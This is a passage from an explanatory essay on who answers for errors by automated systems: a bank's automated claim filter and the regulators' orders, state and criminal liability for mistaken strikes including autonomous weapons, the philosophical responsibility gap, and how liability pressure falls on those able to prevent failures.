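The CFPB order required most of the steps the bank should have taken on its own. It barred the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing a card solely because of an automated filter. The bank had to find the affected customers, including those whose cards were no longer active, and repay the amounts it had wrongly rejected, plus a lump sum for the consequences. Customers who had lost more could submit evidence to an independent administrator, and the bank couldn't make anyone give up the right to sue in exchange for payment.

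The bank, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, also paid penalties of $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the OCC. The penalties come to about $1,200 per rejected claim, on top of compensation for losses that the CFPB's *Bank of America, N.A* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. The sum is large enough to deter a bank, but the order came nearly two years after the first rejections.

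It also depended on regulators willing to act. Hill (2026) reports in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the OCC ended its own order in June 2026. In a similar case about another bank's benefit cards, the CFPB's *U.S. Bank National Association* records that the bureau ended its order in September 2025 and waived any alleged breaches of it. Private lawsuits are slower still. Altshuler Berzon, a law firm representing the customers, reports in *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America’s Summary Judgment Motion* that a judge allowed the claims of more than 100,000 Californians to go to trial in August 2026, almost six years after the filter went live. The court has not yet decided who is right.

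### Who answers for an unlawful strike

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a program chose the target. If a strike breaks the law of armed conflict, the state must stop the violation and make reparation. These rules already cover autonomous weapons. But an honest, reasonable mistake may not break the law, and then the state owes nothing. Victims also rarely have a court to go to, because states are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts over their military actions.

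Carelessness is normally not enough for a war crime, though US military law can punish it as dereliction of duty. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it is a crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians, and the default rule requires intent and knowledge. Some other tribunals have accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An officer who approves a bad target nomination after a hurried look may therefore have committed no war crime, even if many people die.

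Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can also be guilty of crimes they failed to prevent, if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing them. This standard is closer to carelessness, but it applies only if someone under the commander committed a crime, and software cannot commit one.

After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but charged none of them with a crime. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. It punished nobody for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. People chose both targets, so it was already hard to hold anyone criminally responsible before AI.

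Armies sometimes make voluntary payments to express sympathy without admitting fault. The US military offered about $6,000 for each person killed in Kunduz. The United States paid $61.8 million, or about $250,000 each, for the 248 Iranians on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, also without admitting liability. Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice, whereas no government brought a case there for the families in Kunduz.

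Victims have little chance of successfully suing the makers of American weapons. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts are also reluctant to hear claims that arise from combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, passengers' families sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. An appeals court rejected the case in 1992.

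Some protection is sensible, since a company shouldn't pay for risks that the government knowingly accepted. The disclosure condition also gives makers a reason to report faults. It works less well for a learned model, because a maker that does little testing will know of few dangers to disclose.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it and foresee roughly what it will do. Developers can't predict everything a learned system will do, and its users understand it even less. The machine can't be meaningfully punished either.

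In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for civilian deaths. An army therefore shouldn't use weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause, he argued.

The usual reply is that people are responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable system. A commander who releases a poorly tested drone over a town is responsible for the harm it causes, just as one who fires an inaccurate rocket into the town would be. In 2019, states taking part in the UN talks endorsed a similar principle, that accountability can't be transferred to machines. A state can also be responsible even if nobody predicted the particular error.

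This reply works well when people knew, or could easily have found out, that the system was unreliable, but less well when everyone was careful. Suppose a weapon passes 3,000 realistic tests, a commander uses it within its limits, and it attacks a school bus. The state can still pay compensation, but it would be unfair to imprison the commander.

The more common problem is probably that many people each contribute a little to a failure. One person fails to update a database, another skips a check, a company doesn't warn about old data, and an officer approves the target. Each can blame the others, and perhaps none was reckless. AI makes this worse by adding developers and data suppliers. But better records and a named person responsible for each check would make it much easier to see who failed.

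The accountability gap is mostly real for criminal punishment but avoidable for compensation. Under Europe's new product rules, injured patients can already get compensation without proof that anyone was careless, and a state could pay the victims of mistaken strikes on the same basis.

### Do these rules push the right people?

Liability prevents failures only if it reaches someone who could have prevented them. The ratings here are rough judgments:

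| Failure | Who could best prevent it | What it usually costs them | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed card fraud | The bank, and the shop online | Most of the stolen money | Strong |
| False decline | The bank | A fee, perhaps a customer | Weak |
| Missed cancer | The maker and the hospital | Damages, if the patient sues and wins | Moderate, and growing for makers in the EU |
| Needless follow-up scan | The maker and the hospital | Almost nothing | Weak |
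| Strike on a misidentified home | Commanders and the people who maintain target data | Usually nothing personally | Very weak |

The pressure on a maker to prevent failures falls quickly when few victims can make a claim. If a missed cancer does $500,000 of harm but the maker pays in only one case in 20 (invented figures), each miss costs the maker $25,000 on average, so it has a financial reason to spend only a twentieth of what the harm would justify on preventing misses. Higher damages could make up for this, but they would also encourage more defensive scanning, because nobody pays damages for false alarms.

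In all three uses, the law does more about errors when the person harmed can prove a loss and take it to a court or regulator. A cardholder who loses $100 to fraud can do both, but most families of people killed in a mistaken strike have no practical way to get compensation from the attacker, even though their loss is far greater.

Armies have other reasons to avoid such strikes. Soldiers and officers care about killing innocent people, and a missile that hits a house can't be used against a launcher. But that missile would be just as wasted if it hit an empty field, so the military loss doesn't reflect the deaths. Public anger can be another reason, but only for strikes that people hear about.
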